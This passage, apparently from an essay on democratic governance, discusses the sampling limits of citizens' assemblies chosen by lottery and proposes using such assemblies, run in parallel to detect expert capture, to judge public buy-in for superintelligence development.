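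A lottery does not make an assembly fully representative either. Climate Assembly UK sent invitations to 30,000 addresses in 2019, and about 1,750 people accepted, a response of 6%. Organisers can balance the final group by age, education and opinion, but they cannot include the views of people who never reply. With 100 members, a 60–40 vote has a margin of error of about ten points. An assembly is therefore better at finding reasons and compromises than at measuring what the country thinks.

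An assembly could advise on the Statement on Superintelligence's condition of "strong public buy-in". Members might decide how much risk would be acceptable, whether a referendum should follow, and what evidence they would want first. A legislature could agree beforehand to vote on their recommendations within six months and to publish its reasons for rejecting any.

The organisers' choice of experts could still let capture or a narrow group's influence back in. To detect this, a government could run two assemblies on the same question and have different organisations choose the speakers. Two assemblies of 100 people could differ by up to about 14 points through chance alone. If one voted 70–30 for a ban and the other 70–30 against, the briefings probably caused much of that 40-point gap.
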